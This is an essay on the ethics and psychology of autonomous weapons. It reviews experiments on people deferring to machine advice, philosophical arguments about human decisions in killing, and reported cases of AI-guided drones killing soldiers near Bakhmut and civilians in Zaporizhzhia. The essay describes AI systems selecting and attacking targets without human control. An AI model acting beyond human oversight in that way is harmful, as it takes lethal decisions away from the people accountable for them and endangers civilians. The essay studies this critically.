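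In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. Next, a robot gave its own answer. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had not analysed the photographs and was programmed to agree with the participant in half the rounds and disagree in the other half, whoever was right.

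| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Their decisions about the missile followed a similar pattern. When the robot disagreed, the students went against their first identification 61.9 per cent of the time, and the online participants 66.7 per cent. Because people almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, the loss of accuracy across all rounds was only about half the loss shown in the table.

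The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box changed people's minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid. A weapon's program would therefore not need a face for people to defer to it.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, since the robot's introduction had included a warning that it could be wrong. But it was reasonable for participants to listen, because they never learned whether their answers were correct, and the students who changed their minds had rated their confidence in their first answer at only 49 out of 100. They could have become suspicious of how often the robot disagreed. It contradicted them in six of 12 rounds, while a perfect adviser would have contradicted the average student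 in about three. To notice this, though, the students would have needed to know how accurate they were.

The experiments therefore show that unsure people readily give up correct answers when a machine contradicts them. There was no human adviser to compare with the robot, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted a person just as much.

Participants were less willing to change their answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues see this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If it carries over to war, people might resist a machine's advice more when it mistakes an ally for an enemy than when it mistakes an enemy for an ally. But the participants formed their own view before hearing the robot's. Many targeting systems show the recommendation first, so an officer may never form the view that would make them hesitate.

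### Advice about facts and advice about morals

People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared robot and human advisers. People advised by the robot often doubted its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in that group mentioned following the robot's advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

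These were people's own explanations, which may leave out influences they did not notice. Even if accurate, they are compatible with Holbrook's results, because most people expect a machine to do well at tasks like remembering a symbol. But a decision to kill can depend almost entirely on a question of fact. An officer who would never let a program decide whether an attack was justified might still accept its identification of a building as a barracks, and the attack may then seem obviously justified.

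### Whether trained soldiers would defer as much

Training gives people their own grounds for judging a computer's advice, but wrong advice can still mislead them. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who got correct advice from a computer did better than those who got none, and pilots who got wrong advice did worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the American research centre CSET, concludes that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

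Experience with a system might make the problem worse. In the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues, the advice was wrong about half the time. An operator whose system has been right for months has much better reason to trust it, and little practice in catching its rare errors. Long use can also change people's standards. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports non-military experiments in which people kept making a biased AI's errors after it stopped helping them. A soldier who learned the job from a faulty program might therefore rarely reject its recommendations, even after careful thought.

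It is less clear how real danger would affect these decisions. An officer might check a warning more carefully for fear of killing a child, or accept it at once for fear of an incoming missile. Holbrook and colleagues admit that their task was not particularly stressful and bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Most laboratories can do no more than ask participants to imagine dead children, and the participants still know that they are playing a game.

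Deferring to the machine is sometimes the right choice. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), an American naval commander, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose Aegis system needs an operator's permission to fire. A salvo of supersonic missiles appears, the crew have less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume there will be time for it. Experiments that measure only how often people accept bad advice leave out the harm from rejecting good advice.

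### How psychologists measure the feeling of control

The simplest way to measure someone's sense of agency is to ask how much they felt they caused something. But people may infer the answer from who was in charge, or say what makes them look good, so many psychologists prefer an indirect measure called intentional binding.

Patrick Haggard and colleagues described the effect in 2002. When people chose to press a key and heard a tone a quarter of a second later, they judged the press to have come later than it did and the tone earlier, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were. In later experiments, people often just estimate the interval between their action and what followed, and researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

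Critics doubt that the effect has much to do with intention. Marc Buehner, in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), found some binding even when people only watched a machine press the button, though less than when they pressed it themselves. He argues that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. Suzuki and colleagues, in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), found binding when people in virtual reality only watched a hand press a button. If these critics are right, a change in binding may indicate how strongly someone connects two events, but not whether they feel they are the one acting.

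### The same button press with more automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used intentional binding to study people supervising an aircraft in a simulator. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in their path, avoiding it involved choosing a new heading, setting it on the controls, and pressing a button to put it into effect. The computer took over one more of these tasks from one condition to the next.

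| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay each time. After each set of nine trials, they also rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each additional task the computer performed, they estimated the delay as longer and rated their own part in the manoeuvre lower.

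The first and third conditions are the most relevant to weapons. In both, the participant pressed the same button, and the aircraft turned after the same delays. But the delays seemed longer in the third condition, where the computer had chosen and set the heading. How much people felt in control of the result apparently depended partly on what they had done before pressing the button. An operator who consents to a computer's proposed shot is in much the same position as participants in the third condition.

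The experiment was small, which limits the conclusions it can support. Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. In the fully automatic condition there was no press to time, so participants judged the delay from a light and a sound instead, and that difference might explain part of the result. Berberian and colleagues also take a close correlation between the estimates and the ratings (an average of −0.84) as evidence that binding measures the sense of agency. But they calculated it for each person from only four conditions, and any two things that change steadily with automation would correlate closely across so few, even if they had different causes.

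*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a later review, interprets the result partly as a weaker perception of the link between cause and effect, which is close to Buehner's view. The participants' ratings need less interpretation. People felt they had caused less when they had done less, so the feeling was largely accurate.

### Acting under orders, and with an AI

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues had volunteers take turns giving each other real, painful electric shocks, or taking each other's money, in return for a small payment. Sometimes the volunteers chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. A tone followed each key press, and the volunteers estimated the delay. They estimated longer delays when obeying orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency.

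This experiment is closer to war than the ones with drones and robots because it involved harm, though the volunteers knew that nobody would suffer lasting injury. It is less relevant to computers, because a computer's recommendation is not an order. It applies better to an officer who expects a reprimand for every recommendation they refuse.

Giving orders may have a similar effect. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with machines, describes an experiment in which commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they made others act than when they acted themselves. If that is generally true, a commander and a subordinate could carry out an attack without either fully feeling that they had done it. A commander who gives the job to a machine might feel much the same, but an experiment with human subordinates can't establish that.

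Salatino and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with military cadets in the preprint *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, was stronger in the morally difficult situations. But they said they felt less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs that behaved differently.

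The two results don't conflict, because they come from different comparisons. They suggest that the indirect measure and people's own reports can change independently, unlike in Berberian's experiment. A hard moral choice may make people concentrate on what they are doing, while an AI's involvement lets them put some of the blame on it. Cadets resemble officers more than most volunteers do, but many have probably never had to make such a decision outside an exercise.

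### Why a weaker feeling does not mean a weaker act

The researchers measured only people's feeling of agency, so these experiments do not show that automation takes agency away. An action can be someone's own even if it hardly feels that way. Caspar's obedient volunteers, for example, knew that the key would give a shock and pressed it on purpose.

The measurements also cover only a few seconds, so we can't learn anything from them about an officer who switched a gun to automatic hours before it fired and, like the man with the time bomb, was asleep when it killed someone.

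People can also feel in control when they aren't. A pedestrian may press the button at a crossing where the lights run on a fixed timer, and believe the button stopped the traffic. Berberian and colleagues hope their work could lead to guidelines for increasing the feeling of control. This might be welcome in a cockpit where the pilot really is in control. But if a designer gave a weapon a firmer button, a quicker response and a satisfying sound, the operator might feel responsible for a choice they had no way to assess.

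The feeling may still affect what people do next. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, a study of continuous control, notes that researchers have linked the feeling to responsibility and regret, and have proposed that losing it is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails. An operator who feels that the machine is doing the shooting may watch it less closely and be slower to stop it.

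There is little direct evidence that weapon operators who feel less in control are worse at stopping a bad shot. Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better. Operators may also respond slowly because they have had nothing to do and stopped paying attention. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change how much in control people feel without changing how busy they are, and measure whether they stop a bad shot.

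### Whether a computer makes killing easier

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that the screens and controls through which people use a weapon can act as a "moral buffer" that lets them distance themselves from what they are doing. The distance is partly physical, because a missile's operator may be more than 1,000 miles from the target. It is also psychological, because people may come to treat the computer as an authority and feel that it made the decision.

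One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate a patient's chances of survival. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors, but she thinks a busy doctor could come to feel that the program had decided to end life support. Another example is a tool for planning missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog made planning people's deaths feel too much like a game.

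She presents the moral buffer as a possibility and does not test it. For the effect of distance, she relies largely on Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the stranger, but only 35 per cent when he was out of sight. Milgram's 70 per cent comes from a version in which people had to force the stranger's hand onto a metal plate. When he was in the same room but they didn't have to touch him, 60 per cent refused, still far more than when he was out of sight.

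But Milgram's experiments did not involve a computer, and distance is not the same as automation. An artillery crew that loads and aims its gun by hand may be many kilometres from the people it kills and never see them. A drone operator may be on another continent but watch a man on video for days before killing him. Distance might make it easier for the crew to fire, but the video could make it harder for the operator by showing the victim as a person.

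Some evidence suggests that people shift responsibility to computers. Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. The cadets in Salatino's study also felt less responsible when they worked with an AI. Neither result shows that people become more willing to kill. A direct test would keep the distance and the view of the victim the same, change only how much the computer did, and record how often people agreed to cause harm.

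There is better evidence on how to get people to check a computer's work. In an experiment that Cummings describes, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) told some participants in simulated flights that they would have to justify their performance. These participants accepted fewer wrong instructions from the computer, missed fewer problems it had not flagged, and did better overall. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task, but this might exclude the one analyst who knew that the target was a school.

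What people have to justify probably matters. Having to explain every approval gives an officer a reason to look for mistakes, whereas having to explain only refusals makes it easier to approve.

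## Whether each killing needs its own human decision

An officer who switches a gun to automatic may kill a pilot intentionally with only a general intention to destroy attackers. Some philosophers think that killing a person also calls for a decision about that person, made by a human who can still change their mind. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* treats the need to keep human agency and intent in such decisions as a central reason for limiting autonomy. It separates this reason from doubts about the technology, because the need would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly.

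A weapon that kills the wrong people is objectionable for reasons that have little to do with agency, so it helps to assume at first that an autonomous weapon kills only people whom soldiers could lawfully kill. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes much the same assumption when he tests these arguments, although he finds it hard to see how a machine could ever tell soldiers from civilians.

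### Someone who could still hold fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, though the laws of war would have allowed it. He admitted he was a poor shot, but also wrote that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

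An automatic weapon would have fired. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, says that when artificial agency replaces human agency at the point of firing, people can no longer revise a decision to kill. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is valuable that somebody can refrain from killing a person until the last moment, even when the killing is permissible.
2. A person at the trigger can refrain for any reason, including one that nobody foresaw.
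3. Once someone has set a weapon to fire by itself and can no longer intervene, it will fire at whatever matches its settings.
4. Setting the weapon therefore gives up something valuable.

The law permits soldiers to kill an enemy who is asleep or washing, even if his death would achieve nothing. Sparing him is optional, so Premise 1 may seem odd, but we may want someone there who could see that killing him would be pointless. Designers could program a weapon to spare people without rifles, but they would probably not have thought to make it spare a man holding up his trousers.

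Premise 2 is true only of a person who can see the target and has a moment to think. A consent button would not give an operator with three seconds and a radar symbol the view of the target and the time to think that Orwell had.

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells and mines that stay active for years. Leveringhaus himself concludes that his argument is not enough to show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant. One way to save part of the argument is to ask how much could change between the last chance to refrain and the victim's death. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so whatever justified firing it probably still holds. A weapon that searches an area all day may encounter a situation its user never imagined, and a mine may do so long after the war has ended, which makes the mine worse by this measure than many modern autonomous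 weapons.

The power to refrain can also lead to harm. The soldier whom Orwell spared might have killed one of Orwell's friends the next day. Someone who values mercy in war has to accept that other people will sometimes suffer because of it.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a program could follow. The other would apply even to a machine that always chose the same targets as a good soldier. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He follows every rule and shoots only enemy soldiers, but there still seems to be something wrong with his killings. The second objection has three steps:

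1. A justified killing is worse in at least one way if whoever decides on it does not do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, but it does not act for reasons.
3. Its killings are therefore worse in at least one way than those of a good soldier who kills the same people.

The second step assumes that the weapon makes the decision. If the killing is the officer's act, the officer's reasons are the ones to judge, and defending a ship is a good reason. The weapon's lack of reasons then matters no more than a bullet's. *Autonomised harming* describes a system's independence from human agency as the result of an earlier human decision, which also directs attention to the person who decided.

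Purves and his co-authors could answer that the officer had a reason to switch on the gun but no reason to kill this particular pilot. This matters less if only attacking aircraft could match the target profile, because the officer's reason then covers each of them in advance. But if a lost airliner could match it too, the officer's reason may not apply to the people the gun kills.

Real soldiers also kill from fear, obedience, revenge or drilled habit. If killing were wrong whenever the motive was poor, hardly anyone could rightly fight even a just war. An army choosing between a racist soldier and a machine that would hit the same targets might reasonably prefer the machine because it does not hate anyone. The argument shows at most that a machine is worse than a good soldier in one way, and the machine could still be better in others.

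Some philosophers think the argument would rule out too much. A driverless car that must swerve towards one person or another has no reasons either, yet few people would ban such cars on that ground. A defender of the argument can reply that driverless cars, unlike weapons, are not made to kill people.

### Being considered by the person who kills you

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued in 2013 that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued a year earlier that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered it. Put together, their argument is:

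1. Killing someone is compatible with their dignity only if a human being has considered that person and judged that the killing is justified.
2. Nobody considers the individuals whom an autonomous weapon kills.
3. Such a weapon therefore violates its victims' dignity, even if they are soldiers whom it is lawful to kill.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, include concern for dignity in their account of control. One of the roles they would reserve for people is "moral agency enactor", meaning someone whose moral judgement goes into the decision to attack.

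Ordinary warfare makes premise 1 hard to accept. By most estimates, artillery caused the majority of casualties in the First World War, and the gunners saw few of the people they hit. Someone could reply that bombing cities and laying mines do violate dignity, as many people already believe. But it would be much harder to say this of gunners who fire back at the enemy guns shelling them without considering any of the enemy gunners as individuals.

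Leveringhaus raises a different difficulty. On the usual view of the ethics of war, soldiers in combat have no moral claim not to be attacked by the enemy, and their own states already use them as instruments. Civilians do have such a claim, but someone who programs a weapon to kill them wrongs them in the same way as someone who bombs them. The wrong lies in how the weapon is used, and other weapons could be used the same way.

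People who are killed may also gain nothing from having been considered first. A sniper might watch a man smoke and read a letter for 20 minutes before shooting him. The sniper has given him more attention than most soldiers ever give an enemy, but this does the man no good, and his family might think it makes the killing worse. Most soldiers facing death would probably care more about whether they could survive or surrender than about whether a person had considered them first.

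*Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* concludes that the best-known versions of the dignity argument do not establish that killing by machines necessarily violates dignity. On this view, the dispute is about how to express respect for conscious life, and people need to settle that first. Neither burial nor cremation is disrespectful in itself, but where everyone buries the dead, cremating a stranger's body without asking probably is. A society could likewise come to treat a human decision as the proper way to show that it takes killing seriously. Ignoring that requirement could then be an insult, even though it would be partly a convention and nobody could derive it from the idea of dignity alone.

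### Killing as a routine

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic are more concerned with what happens to the people who do the killing. Supporters of autonomous weapons often point out that machines do not panic or seek revenge. Schwarz and Renic answer that many of the worst crimes in history were not outbursts of passion. The killers sorted their victims into categories and worked through them methodically. The argument can be set out in four steps:

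1. People hold back from killing partly because they see the victims as individuals and feel the weight of what they are doing.
2. Processing people by category, as a matter of routine, weakens this restraint.
3. Autonomous weapons select people by category and make killing more routine.
4. Armed forces that rely on them will therefore tend to kill with less restraint.

Unlike the first three arguments, this one includes a prediction, so evidence could count against it. It has some historical support. In 1941, German squads shot Jewish civilians at close range in the occupied Soviet Union. Heinrich Himmler worried about the effect on the shooters, and the SS introduced vans that killed people with exhaust gas, partly to spare the shooters. The vans helped the murders continue when the shooters' reluctance might have hindered them.

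But close contact does not reliably restrain people. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers used machetes, often on neighbours they had known for years. Distance does not always hide the victim either, since drone operators can see the people they kill. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* reports an engineering student's ironic suggestion that if remote weapons dehumanise their operators, we should remove the operators. That would not answer Schwarz and Renic, because commanders could still send out the machines, without even an operator's distress to make them hesitate.

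Nobody has yet shown by experiment that automation itself makes people more willing to kill, so the conclusion may not follow even if step 3 is true. The argument also applies to a headquarters where people approve long lists of names by hand. If routine is what erodes restraint, requiring separate approval for each name will not help much once those approvals become routine.

### If machines made fewer mistakes

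So far the weapons have hit only lawful targets. According to Leveringhaus, the main moral argument for them is that they might follow the rules of war more strictly than people do and so reduce suffering. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that some people expect them to make warfare more ethical.

Suppose that soldiers mistakenly kill ten civilians in every 100 attacks, and that machines would kill five. Anyone who insists on a human decision each time must then justify five more deaths per 100 attacks. Any of the four arguments that depends on what a victim gains from a human decision seems too weak to do this, since those five people would surely prefer to live. If the difference were one death in 10,000 attacks, the arguments might be strong enough. It is hard to say how large the difference must be to outweigh them, and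 the answer may depend on how many other people would eventually die from a loss of restraint.

Usually, however, a soldier can also decide with a machine's help. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009, when he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants such software to inform the person who decides, not replace them.

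He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. On a street, a crouching child might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. One officer's mistake can't show whether people with computers would do better there than computers alone, especially if people tend to defer to the computer. But it suggests that the comparison will differ between sea and town, so no single error rate could settle the matter for all autonomous weapons.

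### Why the Phalanx troubles few people

Even people who want to ban autonomous weapons seldom object to a Phalanx gun shooting down a missile. Its usual targets have nobody inside, a person would have hardly any time to decide, and the gun is defending a ship under attack. We can find out which of these features matters most by changing them one at a time.

Suppose first that the gun fires at a crewed aircraft diving towards the ship, with everything else the same. The four arguments now apply, because a person could be killed. Many people would probably still accept automatic fire, because the pilot appears to be attacking and the ship's crew has only seconds to respond. But they would want to be much surer of what the gun had detected. With a pilot aboard, automatic fire needs a justification, which self-defence and lack of time might provide.

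If a small boat approached instead of the aircraft, and took more than a minute to reach the ship, officers could look at it, call to the people aboard and fire a warning shot. A gun that killed those people without anyone looking at them would be hard to defend. Most of the objection would disappear if the boat were remotely controlled and packed with explosives, and the officers were certain nobody was aboard. They would have just as long to decide, but having that time matters mainly because someone may die.

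Whether a weapon is used for defence matters only indirectly to whether each target needs a human decision. A drone that flew into enemy territory to destroy unattended missile launchers would be attacking, and sending it might be reckless or unjust, but nobody would say that each launcher needed its own human decision. Defence helps because a defensive gun stays beside what it protects, so its targets have usually come towards it, which is some evidence that they are hostile. An attack drone lacks that evidence because it goes to where people already are.

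A border sentry gun is also defensive, but its target is a person. Samsung designed one, the SGR-A1, for the border between North and South Korea. Israel has placed remotely operated machine guns along the edge of Gaza. They can find and follow a target by themselves, but a soldier must give the command to fire. Israeli sources say authorising a killing can take less than two minutes. Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, can lock on to a person up to 3 kilometres away, and it plays a spoken warning before firing. It can fire automatically, but its maker, DoDAAM, reports that every customer has configured it to wait for human confirmation. They may have chosen this more out of concern about lawsuits or malfunctions than about dignity.

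| Weapon and target | Would someone die? | Time for a person to look | Purpose | What a match with the profile shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, missile | Not usually | Seconds | Defence | Something fast is heading for the ship |
| Phalanx, crewed aircraft | Yes | Seconds | Defence | The same, though a friendly aircraft may match |
| Phalanx, small boat | Yes | A minute or more | Defence | Little, since fishing boats also come close |
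| Sentry gun, person at a border | Yes | Often a minute or more | Defence | Somebody is there |
| Drone hunting soldiers | Yes | Often minutes | Attack | Something looks like a soldier |

The most important feature is whether the weapon targets people, and the last column of the table suggests one reason. A missile matches the Phalanx's profile because of its speed and course, which also make it dangerous, but a person matches a sentry gun's profile by being warm or upright, which does not make anyone dangerous. An infiltrator, a refugee and a deserter coming to surrender might all match that profile.

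Another reason is that someone who matches a weapon's profile for human beings can do nothing to stop matching it. A tank crew, by contrast, can climb out and run, and a weapon that targets tanks will no longer target them.

The distinction is blurry, because destroying an occupied tank kills the people inside, and whoever sets a weapon to do this usually intends those deaths. Leveringhaus suggests armed forces may prefer to target tanks, missiles and submarines anyway, which are easier to identify. He thinks deaths caused as a side effect then become a more serious moral problem than intended ones.

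### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the magazine New Scientist reported what may have been the first confirmed use of autonomous drones to kill people. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, gives the fullest account. About two years earlier, ten quadcopters had been instructed to search an area of the front near Bakhmut and destroy whatever their recognition software found. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. The operators had no video and could not intervene.

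Nobody recorded the attack. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*). This inspection could show that soldiers were dead and a truck was wrecked, but it is weaker evidence of what killed them, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that front. The date is also uncertain, because the Ukrainian summary places the test during Ukraine's counter-offensive, mostly in 2023, but two years before the report would be 2024.

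Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology. According to Small Wars Journal, which qualifies its judgement of the case with "if true", he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. His account may still be true, and it isn't obvious that he gained by describing a test of something the rules prohibit. For now, the evidence for the deaths is mainly his word and an inspection that outsiders have not been able to check. An earlier UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths there.

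If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the attack was a clear case of killing people whom nobody had considered. It was offensive, the drones could target people, and no one could call them off after they went autonomous. He said the drones would destroy everything they found in the area, which would presumably have included a wounded man or a soldier trying to surrender.

The people who launched the drones nevertheless made much the same decision as a commander who orders a barrage on a field, which also kills people nobody has considered. But a drone can search for a man who takes cover in a ditch, where a shell might miss him. The drones may also leave an empty field next to him alone, which shells would hit, so they could be safer than shells for anyone their software did not recognise as a target.

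### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and the 19-year-old student Tetiana Bubynets. Early reports gave a lower toll, but the deaths are not in serious doubt. The New York Times reported in August that artificial intelligence had guided the drone without an operator.

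The evidence for this comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's findings, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Investigators said an unencrypted module held terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

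Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can follow a preset route without choosing anything, so the missing antennas alone would prove little. The code is better evidence, but the claims about what it shows come from the Ukrainian experts. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules were its product. Meduza notes that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Outlook India adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drones choose their own targets. Russia was probably testing such drones in the city, but it is somewhat less certain that the one that killed the civilians was choosing a target when it exploded.

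If the Ukrainian account is correct, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to choose the exact target itself, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up there, so neither the operators nor the software picked out the people who died.

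Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths and says the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". This understates their role, since they also chose the petrol station. An ordinary drone on a preset route to the same tanks could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. The gravest human decision seems to have been the choice to attack a place full of fuel where civilians were likely to be, and the operators could make that choice without artificial intelligence.

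The colonel in charge of the city's air defences told the newspaper that machines were making the decisions to strike, but a drone expert from the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the system a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Both descriptions fit a drone that chooses which tank to hit at a petrol station people have selected.

The strike also shows the limits of distinguishing between weapons that target objects and weapons that target people. The drone was apparently targeting propane tanks but killed three civilians, while the drones at Bakhmut were targeting anything on a stretch of the front and, as far as anyone has reported, killed only soldiers. Limiting a weapon to objects removes one objection to it, but people who live or work beside those objects may be in as much danger as before.

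### What the public objects to

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) chose uses that differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much control the AI had. The use rated least appropriate in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

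Respondents were considerably more willing to let an AI control drones that disrupted enemy communications than drones that used lethal force, and did not object to autonomy in general. Removing human oversight reduced support more when the AI used lethal force, which fits the comparison between a crewed boat and an empty one.

Most publics did not firmly reject even the least popular use. Its average score on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, or that autonomous weapons are immoral, were less likely to support the automatic defence system, but these views made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together. In both cases, how much people expected society to benefit from AI was a far better predictor of their support.

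The survey's phrase "enemy units" could mean soldiers, tanks or empty vehicles, so the answers do not show whether people mind more about targeting human beings. The system was defensive and was described as destroying only enemies, and Jungherr and his co-authors expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition on principle. The survey also left out Ukraine and Russia, where people have the most reason to think about such weapons.

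A majority can be wrong about what is right, so these answers do not settle whether each killing needs its own human decision. They are most relevant to the version of the dignity argument that depends on how a society shows respect. If respect is partly a matter of convention, it matters that people in all nine countries rated lethal force without a human lowest. But most of them did not rate it very low, and a convention this weak might not last if such weapons became common.

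## Who is responsible when no one chose the target

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom nobody chose as targets, some philosophers think there may be no one who is responsible for the deaths. They consider this possibility reason enough not to use such weapons. They call the problem a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being held responsible.

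### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | What it requires | Who or what can have it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having helped to bring about the death | Anyone or anything, including a storm or a faulty wire | An explanation |
| Moral | Having acted, or failed to act, with enough knowledge and control | A person, and perhaps an organisation | A duty to explain or apologise, and sometimes blame |
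| Criminal | Having committed an offence in the state of mind that the law requires | A person, and in some countries a company | Punishment |
| State | A breach of international law by a state's forces or officials | A state | Reparation |

A state can owe compensation even if no court has convicted anyone. In 1989, Iraq agreed to pay $27.3 million to the families of the 37 sailors who died on the USS Stark, though it had always called the attack a mistake.

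People can also be morally answerable for a harm without being blameworthy, as Himmelreich (2019) points out in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. They then have to explain what they did and perhaps apologise. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation owes the family an explanation even if she made no mistake.

### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the maker. Matthias thinks this is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so gains control of it.

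A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by these records. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. Some machines learn by trial and error, which means they must make mistakes to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for everything they do. He says society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

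The Phalanx falls outside this argument because it applies conditions that its designers wrote, and Matthias accepts that the programmer is always responsible for errors in an ordinary program. Software that engineers train on examples and then freeze before use is a harder case. It no longer changes, but nobody can read its rules as they could read an ordinary program's, and engineers can find out how it behaves only by testing it.

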